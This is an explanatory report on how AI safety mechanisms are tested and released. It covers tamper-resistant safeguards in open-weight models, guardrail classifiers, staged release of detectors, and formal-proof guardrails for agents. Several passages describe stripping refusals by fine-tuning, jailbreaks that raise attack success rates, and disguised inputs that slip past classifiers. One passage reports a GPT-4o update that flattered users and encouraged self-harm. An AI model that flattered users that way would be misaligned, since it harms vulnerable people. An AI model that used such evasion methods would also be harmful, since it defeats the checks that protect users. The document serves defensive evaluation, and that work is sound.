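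However, Hossain and colleagues measured refusals, while TAR's main claim concerned weapons knowledge. Their result therefore bears mostly on refusals, for which TAR's developers had reported only a modest gain. It does not show whether knowledge of hazardous biology stays suppressed through 500 steps of fine-tuning.

The same group also rebuilt seven safeguards from their published descriptions and applied each to three models. Four left the average harm score within 0.04 of the unprotected figure on two of the models. Two others made the Llama models nearly useless on the knowledge test without making them safe. The results were better when the testers weakened the attack to be closer to what several of the developers had planned for. A safeguard called Booster, with its settings tuned to this weaker attack, cut one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Booster's developers could truthfully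 claim that it protects against careless or half-hearted tampering, which would be worth having, but not that it stops a determined attacker.

Testers have also used attacks that need very little computing power. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that such attacks raised success rates against recent safeguards from under 10% to between 16% and 97% on three public collections of harmful requests. The wide range suggests that some safeguards are much better than others, even if none is reliable.

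Casper and colleagues roughly estimate the gap between developers' results and outsiders'. Developers often report that their safeguards resist harmful fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers test the same kinds of safeguard, the best hold for only several hundred steps. The gap is hard to express as a ratio because one step usually uses many examples. Still, it is a reason to discount resistance figures that come only from the developer.

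Published outside tests probably make safeguards look somewhat weaker than they are, because a researcher who fails to break one may have nothing to publish. This is less of a problem for *TamperBench*, which reports every model it tested, including partial successes. For example, the safeguard CRL lowered the harm caused by ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but gave almost no protection against malicious attacks.

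The examiners are also a few dozen specialists who know each other, a much smaller group than Raymond's crowd of readers. Stephen Casper and Kellin Pelrine worked on both *TamperBench* and the survey of open problems. Dan Hendrycks, a senior researcher on TAR, also co-wrote the survey, and the Center for AI Safety, which helped develop TAR, supplied computing power for *TamperBench*. Given the results, these ties don't suggest bias in TAR's favour.

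### Measuring guardrail models

Guardrail models should be easier to examine, because a tester can give one a set of labelled messages and count the harmful ones it passes and the harmless ones it blocks. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have published guardrail models to accompany their main models, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is available under a permissive licence.

Comparing an outsider's score with the developer's is harder. OpenAI has not released all the policies behind gpt-oss-safeguard's accuracy figures, so an outsider could get a lower score because the model is weaker than OpenAI described or because the outsider's policy was less carefully written. Testing procedure can also change a score substantially. With TAR's first version, the same weights scored about 25% or over 45% on the same questions, depending on the procedure. A tester disputing a developer's figure therefore needs to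 publish the policy, the messages and the scoring rule along with the result.

A good score would be useful to a company that intends to keep the guardrail running. It would not show that an open-weight model is safe from deliberate misuse because, as Casper and colleagues point out, anyone who runs their own copy can switch the guardrail off. Only the safeguards inside the weights would then remain, and few developers report having tested those against tampering.

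### Models without a reported tampering test

In July 2025, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues wrote in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that public disclosures did not suggest that developers of open-weight models were comprehensively evaluating the risks that remain once someone removes the safeguards. The following month, OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with a paper on what happened when its own staff fine-tuned them for harmful purposes.

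Casper and colleagues took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released language models in 2025, and read the technical reports for each one's most popular model family. Only the gpt-oss documentation included a tampering evaluation. The reports for the others, including Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemma 3, did not mention one, and neither did the reports for a group of image and video generators that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. No report in either group mentioned training a model to resist tampering, so there is no sign in these documents that leading developers had adopted TAR or anything like it.

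Casper and colleagues selected the language models in their survey by downloads as of 15 October 2025, so it misses later releases. They also warn that a developer may have run a test without reporting it, though an unreported test doesn't help an outsider decide whether to rely on a model. The safeguards in these models are the ones with the most users, and gpt-oss-120b alone had over 3 million downloads a month at the time of the survey.

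Outsiders have done some of the missing testing. Hossain and colleagues tested several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, and in preliminary tests the 32-billion-parameter version reached a harm score of 0.88 after tampering. Outsiders had to wait until the weights were public to run this kind of test, but Alibaba could have run it before release, when it could still have withheld them.

### What attracts examiners

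Outsiders closely examined TAR within four months, while other mechanisms have been public for years without close examination. TAR's four months shouldn't be treated as typical, because when nobody examines a mechanism, there is no paper to report it. The differences between the cases still suggest what a developer can do to attract examination.

Outsiders can test a safety claim only if it is precise enough to be proved wrong. Qi and colleagues say they chose TAR and RepNoise because both papers clearly defined their threat models, meaning what they assume an attacker can do, and stated what would count as failure. Developers who do this may be refuted sooner than vaguer competitors, but Qi and colleagues still recommend it and compare it to the rating of safes. A TL-15 safe has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and the rating does not mean that the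 safe is unbreakable. OpenSSL's developers had made no comparable claim about the function that contained Heartbleed, so sceptics had no specific claim to test.

Outsiders also need code that runs and, for a built-in safeguard, the model's weights. Small models are easier to test thoroughly. TAR's model, with 8 billion parameters, is small enough for a university to fine-tune many times. Hossain and colleagues allowed 40 trials for each of nine attacks on each of 21 models, or 7,560 trials in total. Nearly all of their work was on models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, with only a few preliminary tests on models of 32 and 70 billion. A developer who releases a much larger model should expect fewer thorough tests, unless they also provide computing time.

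Lack of permission to test can be a separate obstacle. According to Casper and colleagues, some major developers of open-weight models do not consistently promise to refrain from legal action against good-faith researchers, and some impede safety evaluations with legal or technical barriers. Developers could easily remove the legal barriers by giving researchers written permission to test.

Finally, outside researchers need a reason to do the work. The researchers who examined TAR published a paper at a leading conference, and *TamperBench* received public research funding and donated computing power. Researchers can earn academic credit for examining a prominent method with a surprising claim. Such credit is much harder to get for examining a small tool such as qedra, whose developer has already supplied open code, a test script and a precisely stated theorem. Breaking qedra's git rules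 would probably not be enough for a conference paper, so its developer is right to budget for a paid review.

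## Judging the risk of misuse and deciding what to withhold

Attackers can also get whatever a developer publishes for examiners. The weights that let outsiders test TAR would have been equally useful to someone practising how to strip its safeguards. Publication can do harm in four main ways, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### How publication can do harm

An attacker who has a copy of a detector can privately test altered content against it and release only what it misses. In *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) argue that any determined attacker who has a trained detector can hide the traces it looks for. They illustrate this with invented characters, including a propagandist and a school bully, but cite no real attack. *SynthID-Image* (2025), which describes Google's invisible watermark for AI-generated images, lends the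 claim some technical support. The watermark's developers consider missed detections particularly easy to cause when the attacker has the model.

According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, researchers used AI design tools to rewrite dangerous proteins such as ricin, and the new versions evaded the screening systems of companies that make DNA to order. The researchers worked only on computers and made no toxin. The scientific paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, identifies the design software as open source. The public tool was the one an attacker would use, so the study is only indirect evidence about the risk of publishing a detector.

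The evidence is much stronger that people remove built-in safeguards from open weights. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models are now the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Few users need the skill to do this themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one professional team can strip a model and upload the result for everyone else. Some people remove refusals for harmless reasons, so the number of stripped models doesn't measure how much harm they cause, but the abuse images do cause harm.

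A mechanism that recognises harm can also be used for other purposes, such as censorship. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever policy its user writes. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) supplies policies on topics such as graphic violence and dangerous challenges, and encourages developers to adapt them. A government could substitute a policy that flags criticism of its officials, without retraining the model. This risk is inferred from how the model works. OpenAI reports no such case, but it might never learn of one because the weights run on other people's machines.

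The claim that detectors help to produce harm also rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. Engineers commonly train image generators by making them fool a detector, so a published detector could help someone train a generator whose fakes are harder to detect. Watermark detectors carry a more specific risk. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, explain that in most current schemes the detector contains the secret key that the generator uses to add the mark. Anyone who holds the detector can therefore forge the mark, perhaps to discredit a genuine photograph. A dataset of harmful requests could help an attacker fine-tune away a model's refusals, but Tse and colleagues note that the attacker can get a safety-trained model to write such examples.

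Finally, a public badge or score can make people trust a mechanism too much. Facebook funded a contest for deepfake detectors in 2020. Leibowicz and colleagues report that the entry that came first on videos Facebook had made was about 83% accurate on those videos but about 57% accurate on real users' videos, where it ranked 905th. The best entry on users' videos was about 65% accurate, and tossing a coin would give 50%. Even the 65% figure overstates the detector's practical value, because synthetic videos are rare. Among a million videos of which 1,000 are synthetic, a detector that is right 65% of the time on both kinds would correctly flag 650 and wrongly flag about 350,000.

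The contest shows that a published score can mislead, but not that relying on one harmed anyone. There is also evidence that people misread labels. Susser and colleagues recount that Meta changed its labelling policy after users complained that it labelled retouched photographs as if AI had made them entirely. They also worry that policymakers will adopt watermarks as an easy fix and neglect harder questions, but that is a prediction.

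### Whether secrecy works better

Supporters of publication reply that secrecy also fails, because attackers can learn about a closed mechanism by using it. Leibowicz and colleagues calculate that someone who keeps altering a video will need 1,000 attempts on average to get it past a detector that is 99.9% accurate. The calculation crudely assumes that each altered copy has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through, but it shows what an attacker can do with unlimited attempts. Google keeps the specification of its SynthID watermark closed and offers a public detector. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, reports that internet users have nevertheless made tools that they claim remove the mark, though the tools may not work.

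Supporters of secrecy can answer that the owner of a closed mechanism can respond to attacks. If each account is limited to 100 checks a day, those 1,000 attempts take one account ten days, and the owner may notice them. An attacker with ten accounts needs one day, unless the owner bans the accounts. OpenAI limits the rate of requests to its detection service for software developers, and only organisations it has granted access can use the service. Owners can also withdraw a faulty model. In April 2025, after outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI cannot recall.

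The counter-reply is stronger for some mechanisms than for others. A model stripped of its safeguards that can help with weapons work remains dangerous even if its developer publishes better versions. An old copy of a guardrail is much less useful to an attacker once users have installed a new one, unless the same disguises also get past the new one. But getting users to install it is difficult. Tse and colleagues observe that a fix to an open model reaches only the downstream developers who adopt it, whereas the host of a closed model can correct it for everyone at once.

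### Marginal risk

A developer should assess the marginal risk of publication, which is the harm it would add to what attackers could already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for doing this. The assessor identifies the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without the release. The assessor then gathers evidence of what the release would add, estimates how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

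Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and one automated account on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000. But open image models let someone with little skill make pictures of a chosen person, and many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is not feasible. The researchers found considerable marginal risk. They found little marginal risk from software that finds security holes, because attackers already had such tools, there was no evidence that they had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same models on their own systems.

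Those findings date from February 2024, and the one on security holes relied on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. By August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.AI was worried enough about dual use to let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model before it published the weights. Evaluators need to date their assessments of marginal risk and repeat them when models improve.

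The risk of a release also depends on what it is compared with. A release may add little to what attackers can get from existing open models but a lot to what they can get from a closed service with working safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues warn assessors not to assume that the closed service's safeguards work. They examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had not completed all the steps. That doesn't make the six studies wrong, but they could not by themselves show that open release had increased the risk.

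Small increases in risk can compound into a large one. If ten releases each raise the risk by 5% over the one before, the total rises by 63%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) therefore recommends first deciding how much risk is tolerable, then comparing each release with that fixed level. Otherwise, every developer can truthfully say that its own release made little difference.

The decision to publish or withhold depends on the benefit to defenders as well as the marginal risk, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no way to weigh one against the other. Publishing a safety mechanism can help outsiders find its faults and protect companies that could not have built it themselves. A developer can rarely measure the risks and benefits in the same units, but can at least list them for each part of the mechanism. If a part would help many defenders and reveal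 nothing that attackers couldn't easily discover, the developer should publish it.

### A release procedure

The following steps put the irreversible decisions last.

1. List the parts. Code, rules, weights, thresholds, training data and test records carry different risks, so a single decision for the whole package will be wrong for some of them. The list should include the repository's history, because git keeps files that the developer has since deleted.

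2. Name who gains from each part. Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations. It is worth being equally specific about defenders. A small company that cannot train a classifier gains far more from published weights than a large one that already has its own.

3. Test each part before release, giving the testers the same access that the public would have. For weights this includes fine-tuning them for harmful purposes, and for a detector it means letting testers attack a private copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls for release decisions to depend on concrete, testable criteria. The developer should write these down before seeing the results, when there is less temptation to move the line.

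4. Notify affected deployers, meaning the organisations that run the mechanism or a similar one. If publication would reveal a weakness in their systems, they need time to repair it. In the protein project, Microsoft's researchers worked confidentially with partners for ten months and delayed publication until screening companies had widely adopted the repairs. It is wise to agree a date in advance, or one slow company can hold up publication indefinitely.

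5. Publish in stages, starting with what the developer can still withdraw. Each stage may reveal a use that nobody predicted. OpenAI launched its public verification tool for images and added audio and automated access in July 2026. Staging protects nobody unless the developer watches what happens and has decided what would stop the next stage.

6. Provide a channel for reporting faults. The experts whom Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked the sharing of incidents and other security information second in importance among all the measures they considered. OpenAI takes suggestions for its teen-safety policies through a public repository, which suits translations and better wording. A working way round a guardrail should go to a private address first, because a public report would tell attackers about it before the repair is ready.

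Even a careful developer will fail to foresee some uses. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats testing and staged release as a first filter against the most foreseeable harms, backed by other defences.

### Four ways to release a part

For each part, the developer has at least four options apart from keeping it secret.

| | What outsiders can check | What attackers get | Can the developer reverse it? |
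|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Everything in the part, including how it stands up to attack | A private copy to study and alter | No |
| Code without thresholds or data | The design and any rules in the code | The method, from which a capable team can build its own version | No, but the developer can still withhold the rest |
| Access for vetted researchers | Whatever the agreement covers, though the public must trust the researchers | Little, unless someone leaks a copy or loses a password | Yes for a hosted service, no for downloaded copies |
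| Delayed release | Nothing until the date, then everything | The same, but after defenders have had time to prepare | Only before the date |

Full release is the only option that lets a sceptic with no connections check the whole component. Publishing code while withholding thresholds and data is a compromise that hinders small organisations more than well-funded attackers. Leibowicz and colleagues expect that withholding a detector's trained weights may greatly increase the effort needed to defeat it. However, a well-funded attacker can still gather data and train a copy, while a small newsroom doing the same will probably end up with a poor detector. Withholding thresholds alone protects little if attackers can query the running system and see where it starts to block.

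Microsoft's protein project is a working example of vetted access. Its researchers sorted their data and code into tiers by hazard and gave them to IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and purpose. If a committee of experts approves them, they sign an agreement before receiving anything. Microsoft also paid for an endowment to keep the scheme going, and IBBIS may declassify material once the risk has passed. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a similar proposal by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello to set access to each biological AI tool according to its level of risk.

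Vetting costs money and excludes people. Leibowicz and colleagues fear that journalists in poorer countries would go without detectors if nobody funded organisations to vet those journalists. Vetting is also a weak protection for anything people download. Meta restricted access to its first LLaMA model in 2023, but unauthorised copies soon circulated. Kapoor and colleagues cite the release as evidence that such restrictions are hard to enforce. Where possible, vetted researchers should run their tests on a machine the developer controls.

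Delay is worthwhile when someone will use the time, as screening companies did to repair their software. If no deployer has anything to repair and the developer plans no further tests, delay only postpones both the harm and the benefit.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a small company has built a guardrail called Gatepost, which stops customer-service chatbots from helping with fraud. It has three parts. A rule engine blocks certain actions, such as changing a customer's bank details without confirmation from the customer's phone. A classifier estimates how likely each message is to be part of a fraud. The third part is the dataset used to train the classifier, which contains 20,000 harmful requests, 2,000 of them with full answers, such as finished phishing emails.

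The company should publish the full rule engine now, because doing so adds almost no risk. A fraudster could already discover the rule about bank details by trying to change some, and knowing the rule doesn't help him obtain the customer's phone. Banks and shops would benefit a good deal, because they could read the rules, correct them and see whether they suit their own business.

Before testing the classifier, the company decides to withhold the weights if testers who have them can disguise more than twice as many fraudulent messages successfully as testers who only use a hosted copy. Testers who can only send messages to a hosted copy for a week get 8% of their fraudulent messages past the classifier, while testers who have the weights get 70% past it. The company therefore withholds the weights, but publishes the classifier's code and error rates and offers the current version as a hosted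 service with a limit on requests. The service returns only "allow" or "block", because an attacker could use a numerical score to see which small changes were helping.

Six months after replacing a version, the company publishes the old weights. Outsiders can then check the accuracy figures it gave at the time, while attackers learn about a classifier that the service no longer uses. Some disguises will work on both the old and new versions, so the company tests for this before publishing the old weights and postpones publication if too many do. This disadvantages a hospital that cannot send patients' messages to an outside service, since it must use old weights that attackers can study. If both groups of testers had got about 8% of their messages through, the company should have published the current weights and spared the hospital this problem.

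For the dataset, the company chooses vetted access and first removes the 2,000 answers, because researchers don't need a finished phishing email to check whether the request for it has the right label. Most of the requests would add little to what a fraudster could write unaided. But 300 of them are disguised messages that got past earlier versions of Gatepost, and testers find that they also get past two competitors' filters. The company warns both competitors and waits 90 days, a common period in software security, before giving the requests to researchers who sign an agreement. It still does not publish them, because the disguises may work on filters whose owners it has not thought to warn.

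The public gets a count of requests in each category and a cryptographic fingerprint of each request, a short code computed from its text. Anyone with a set of test questions can compute their fingerprints and look for matches. A match would show that the classifier had seen that question in training. This finds only exact copies, so a vetted researcher should also look for close paraphrases.

The company should give the 99% result on its website with the classifier's version, the date and the source of the test messages, instead of displaying a badge that says "99% of fraud blocked". Next to the result, it should state that testers who had the weights got 70% of their messages through.

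## Stating a claim of provable safety so that it can be checked

A useful test result comes with the version, the date and the source of the test cases. A claim of proof needs as much detail, because a reader can't tell from the words "provably safe" what the developer proved. Outsiders can check the claim once the developer specifies the system analysed, the property proved, the environment in which it holds, and the assumptions behind the proof. The proof about qedra's git rules, for example, has a clear system, property and environment, but it assumes that qedra receives every git command and interprets it correctly.

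Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a general framework for such claims with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces evidence that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is accurate. In the four-part sentence, the specification is the property, and the world model contains the environment and most of the assumptions.

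Dalrymple and colleagues accept an upper bound on the probability of a violation, as well as a proof, as the verifier's evidence, so "guaranteed" can mean "fails at most once in a million uses". They want the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to allow for more than can really happen as a precaution. They would also like society to decide how much risk is acceptable, ideally through collective deliberation. A sole developer can't arrange that, but can at least state who chose the risk limit and why.

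### A true theorem that misses the harm

In this invented example, a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. A guardrail checks each transfer, and its developer has proved that every allowed transfer above $10,000 has a manager's approval. In symbols, for every transfer *t*,

allowed(*t*) and amount(*t*) > 10,000 implies approved(*t*).

The company advertises its payments as "provably safe". One morning, the agent is deceived by a forged invoice and sends a fraudster $6,000 at 9:00 and another $6,000 at 9:05. No manager approves either transfer, and the guardrail allows both because neither is above $10,000. The theorem is still true, but the company has lost $12,000.

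The fault lies in the specification. It covers transfers one at a time, whereas the company cares about how much money leaves altogether. To repair it, let U(*t*) be the amount of transfer *t* plus all the unapproved transfers that the guardrail allowed in the previous 24 hours. The new theorem is

allowed(*t*) and U(*t*) > 10,000 implies approved(*t*).

At 9:00, U is $6,000 and the payment goes through. At 9:05, U is $12,000, so the guardrail blocks the payment unless a manager approves it. No more than $10,000 can leave the account without approval in any 24-hour period, because the guardrail allows the last unapproved transfer in that period only if U is at most $10,000, and U already includes every earlier unapproved transfer in the period.

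The repair adds an assumption that the guardrail has a complete and current record of earlier transfers, whereas the original rule used only the request and the approval. If another program pays bills from the same account, the record must include those payments too. If two requests arrive at the same moment, the guardrail must not check both against the old total. In LeanGuard, Sankar and colleagues guard against this by recording a reservation before a tool call runs and keeping it if the call's outcome is unknown. A payment that may have failed therefore still counts as spent, which is the kind of caution Dalrymple and colleagues recommend.

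The argument also relies on amounts never being negative. Otherwise the agent could enter a transfer of −$6,000, which would lower the total and allow another theft. "Approved" needs a definition as well, or the agent could use a manager's approval of one $20,000 payment to make a second. LeanGuard ties each confirmation to one exact action and accepts it only once.

| Part | Original claim | Repaired claim |
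|---|---|---|
| System | A rule that checks one transfer | A rule that checks a transfer together with the record of earlier ones |
| Property | Every allowed transfer above $10,000 has a manager's approval | At most $10,000 leaves the account without approval in any 24 hours |
| Environment | Any single request | Any sequence of requests, including simultaneous ones |
| Assumptions | Approvals are genuine, amounts are correct, and every transfer goes through the guardrail | The same, and the record contains every transfer from the account, with no negative amounts |

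The repaired guardrail still lets the agent lose $10,000 a day, or about $300,000 a month. A deceived manager could also approve a much larger payment. The company could require two managers to approve such payments. If each would wrongly accept a forged invoice 1% of the time, both would accept it only 0.01% of the time, provided their mistakes are independent. They probably aren't, because an invoice that fools one manager is more likely to fool the other.

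A limit on the whole account may also delay too many ordinary bills. The company could apply the limit to each recipient separately, but it would have to assume that it can tell when two accounts belong to the same person, because a fraudster with two accounts could otherwise receive $6,000 in each.

### Three guardrails from 2026

Three papers from 2026 present guardrails based on formal proof. In LeanGuard, a policy consists of permits, requirements and prohibitions. The guardrail allows a tool call only if a permit covers it, every relevant requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and all checks run without error. Sankar and colleagues gave the policy language a separate mathematical meaning in a logic that can express conditions about the past, such as "the customer confirmed this exchange". They proved that every call LeanGuard allows satisfies the policy as interpreted in that logic.

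*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie and Rashi, 2026) describes the Lean-Agent Protocol, a guardrail for financial agents. An AI system called Aristotle translates a firm's rules from English into Lean. The guardrail allows a trade only if Lean can verify that the trade obeys the translated rules.

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a design called ePCA. The agent must describe each action in a fixed format, and the theorem prover z3, which qedra also uses, checks the description against human-written safety rules.

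| | LeanGuard | Lean-Agent Protocol | ePCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The procedure that allows or denies a tool call | A gateway between a trading agent and the market | A checker between an agent and its tools |
| Property | Every allowed call satisfies the formal policy | Every allowed trade should satisfy the translated rules | The agent never reaches a state that breaks the safety rules |
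| Environment | Any policy in LeanGuard's language, with any history of calls | Any trade that the rules can describe | A simplified model in which each action has one known result |
| Main assumptions | Accurate evidence about the outside world; no way round the guardrail | Correct translation; accurate account data; no way round the guardrail | Accurate descriptions of actions; no hidden side effects; no tampering; no way round the guardrail |
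| Left to a language model | First drafts of policies, which people corrected; customers' confirmations in some tests | Translation of the rules | The agent's description of its own action |
| Tests | Five models on two benchmarks | None reported | Two scenarios built for the paper |

LeanGuard has the strongest evidence of the three. Sankar and colleagues tested it on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, where unguarded agents carried out at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids, and agents with LeanGuard carried out none. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guardrail and 70.9% when it explained its refusals to them, a difference that could be due to chance.

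The theorem predicts that no forbidden call will run, so results about what the formal policy left out are more informative. The researchers had a language model judge the conversations against the benchmark's full English policy. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without LeanGuard and 6.5% with LeanGuard and its explanations. The researchers audited the 88 flagged conversations in the guarded group and found that some were the judge's mistakes. Others broke requirements missing from the formal policy or depended on customer confirmations that a language model had generated incorrectly. A false confirmation is as serious as a forged approval in the payment example, because the theorem assumes that the evidence is accurate.

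LeanGuard's tests with malicious instructions also suggest that protection interferes less with useful work when legitimate tasks rarely need to change records. Agents lost most of their useful work overall, but in the telecoms part, where few legitimate tasks required such changes, they completed about 75% of legitimate tasks with or without LeanGuard, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

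Rashie and Rashi make much larger claims on much less evidence. They promise "cryptographic-level compliance certainty" but report no tests of their own. Their figure of 5 microseconds per check comes from Amazon's work on Cedar, a language for access rules, so it does not measure how long their gateway would take to check a trade. They also claim that the design satisfies an American rule on market access, but that rule concerns a firm's whole system of controls and supervision, so no theorem about translated rules can establish compliance with it.

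The paper's example of a trading rule has much the same weakness as the original payment theorem. The rule forbids trades "exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital". Aristotle could translate this as a limit on each trade or on the day's total. Under a per-trade limit measured against capital at the start of the day, ten trades of 9% each could commit 90% of that capital. Lean would accept either version, because both are well-formed rules.

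Lean cannot check whether a translation matches what the compliance officer meant, so Rashie and Rashi claim too much when they argue that Aristotle greatly reduces the risk of translation errors by repairing its work until Lean accepts it. Elsewhere they call the translation layer the system's primary vulnerability, which is a better assessment. To limit the damage if an attacker manipulates the translation, they propose running the Lean checker and the agent's tools inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. This would not stop a wrongly authorised trade, since a trade has to leave the sandbox to reach the market. They sensibly plan to test the system first by comparing its verdicts with those of human compliance staff, before letting it block anything.

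Wu and colleagues give the example closest to the repaired payment guardrail. In their financial scenario, an agent with low privileges may transfer at most 500 units in total and may not change the limit. Their proof is by induction. The system starts in a safe state, and the guardrail blocks any action that would lead to an unsafe one, so the system stays safe. The same argument works for any guardrail that correctly predicts the result of each action. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in the assumption that the agent's formal description of an action matches what the action does.

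Two smaller assumptions also need checking. The proof about split transfers assumes that the running total never falls, but the published rules don't require a transfer amount to be positive. The program may enforce this elsewhere. The other assumption is that every relevant value is known. The guardrail allows an action if z3 finds that the current state, the proposed action and the safety rules can all be true together. If a $20,000 payment arrived with its approval field empty, z3 could satisfy the rules by filling in a manager's approval.

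Wu and colleagues avoid this problem in their examples by giving every value explicitly. Anyone who adapts the design should instead have z3 search for a possible violation, as qedra does, and block the action if it finds one. LeanGuard blocks any call when a value it needs is missing.

ePCA made no errors with any of the five models that completed the financial tests, while a sixth produced no valid runs. A conventional filter, which checked each request on its own, was right only 50% of the time with four of the models. A language model acting as judge was right between 43.3% and 100% of the time. However, the attacks were of two kinds, splitting a payment and changing the limit, and the safety rules addressed both directly. The researchers describe the experiments as illustrative and not statistically representative.

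Their other scenario followed a single attempt to steal data over 12 rounds. The agent read a confidential database while connected to an internal network, and the guardrail then blocked it from switching to the public internet. This demonstrates a history-dependent rule well, but gives little idea of how ePCA would perform against an attack its designers had not considered. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could exploit the gap left by any rule they forgot to write.

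### How many rules a program can enforce

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, April 2026) estimates how much of an agent's conduct such rules can cover. It examines symbolic guardrails, which decide by fixed rules instead of a language model's judgment. The study began with 80 published agent safety and security benchmarks. Of these, 49 gave the agent no safety rules, and 19 gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Only seven stated rules precise enough to check, and the remaining five were unclear.

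The researchers then analysed three sets of rules in detail. After they removed statements that weren't requirements on the agent's behaviour, 126 requirements remained. They judged that symbolic guardrails could enforce 93 of these, or 74%, and one of the researchers wrote a working guardrail for each.

| Benchmark | Agent's job | Requirements a program can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Customer service | 42 of 51 |
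| CAR-bench | In-car voice assistant | 17 of 18 |
| MedAgentBench | Medical records | 34 of 57 |

Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93 requirements. For example, a program can confirm that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. The other five needed more elaborate methods, such as tracking confidential information through the system.

The 74% figure depends heavily on the choice of rules. MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so the researchers generated one with language models and an automated hazard analysis. Excluding that policy raises the share to 59 of 69, or 86%. But the τ²-bench and CAR-bench policies come from the small group of benchmarks that state checkable rules, so neither percentage is a good estimate for agents in general. The percentages also don't measure how much harm the rules prevent. For example, the original payment rule would count as enforceable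 by a simple check, but it didn't stop the fraudster from taking $12,000.

The other 33 requirements concerned things like tone, unsupported statements, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. One prohibits an airline agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues point out that a developer could make this enforceable by blocking compensation until the customer types the word "compensation". That rule is precise, but it would deny compensation to a customer who asks for "money back".

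In 20% to 78% of tasks, agents that had the rules only in their instructions broke rules that a program could have enforced. The guardrails eliminated a large class of these violations without reducing the number of tasks that agents completed. Hong and colleagues suggest that a clear refusal may help an agent find a permitted alternative.

### Why no guardrail can always be right

Some limits on guardrails are mathematical. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually stop. Suppose that a program H could. Then someone could write a program P that runs H on P's own code and runs forever if H predicts that P will stop, but stops if H predicts that P will run forever. H would be wrong about P, so no such H exists.

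Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost every question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain kind of behaviour and others don't, no program can always tell which are which. A version for guardrails is easy to derive. Imagine an exact guardrail that examines any program before it runs, blocks every program that would send $20,000 without approval, and allows all others. Take any program *p* and input *x*, and build a new program *r* that does two things:

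1. It runs *p* on *x* inside a simulator, where *p* cannot send any money.
2. If *p* stops, *r* sends $20,000 without approval.

So *r* sends the money exactly when *p* stops on *x*. The guardrail's verdict on *r* would therefore reveal whether *p* stops. Since *p* and *x* could be anything, the guardrail would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies this construction to agents that write and run code.

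The argument rules out a guardrail that makes no mistakes, but not a conservative one that blocks every harmful program along with some harmless ones. A guardrail is sound if it blocks every action in the class it is meant to block, so one that blocks everything is sound but useless. A more useful guardrail can refuse any program it cannot analyse. LeanGuard does this with general shell commands because it cannot determine their effects in advance. Such tools accounted for 13% of the calls it stopped in attack tests.

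A guardrail can also wait and check the action itself. The payment guardrail then doesn't need to predict whether *r* will ever reach its second step. If *p* stops, the guardrail receives a request for $20,000 with no approval and blocks it. If *p* never stops, no request arrives. This works only if every payment must pass through the guardrail and the request contains enough information to judge the payment.

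Franco and Gershenson's assumptions need the same scrutiny as a developer's claim of safety. Their main results allow programs unlimited time or memory, which no real computer has. They show that safety becomes decidable under suitable finite limits but remains intractable in general, so a perfect check could take far too long in some cases. They also define danger in an unusual way, treating a program as dangerous if it gives the same outputs as a known dangerous program on every input. But the harm from a payment depends on whose money it is and whether anyone approved it, not only on the program that sent it.

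Their result about lists of approved tools applies when the list includes an interpreter, a tool that can run any program. It therefore applies to a coding agent with command-line access, but not to an agent whose only tool sends a payment of a stated amount. They also prove that every reliable method of certifying agents will fail to certify some safe ones, though a company may still be able to certify a particular agent. The claim in the paper's title, that agent safety cannot be verified, is broader than these theorems.

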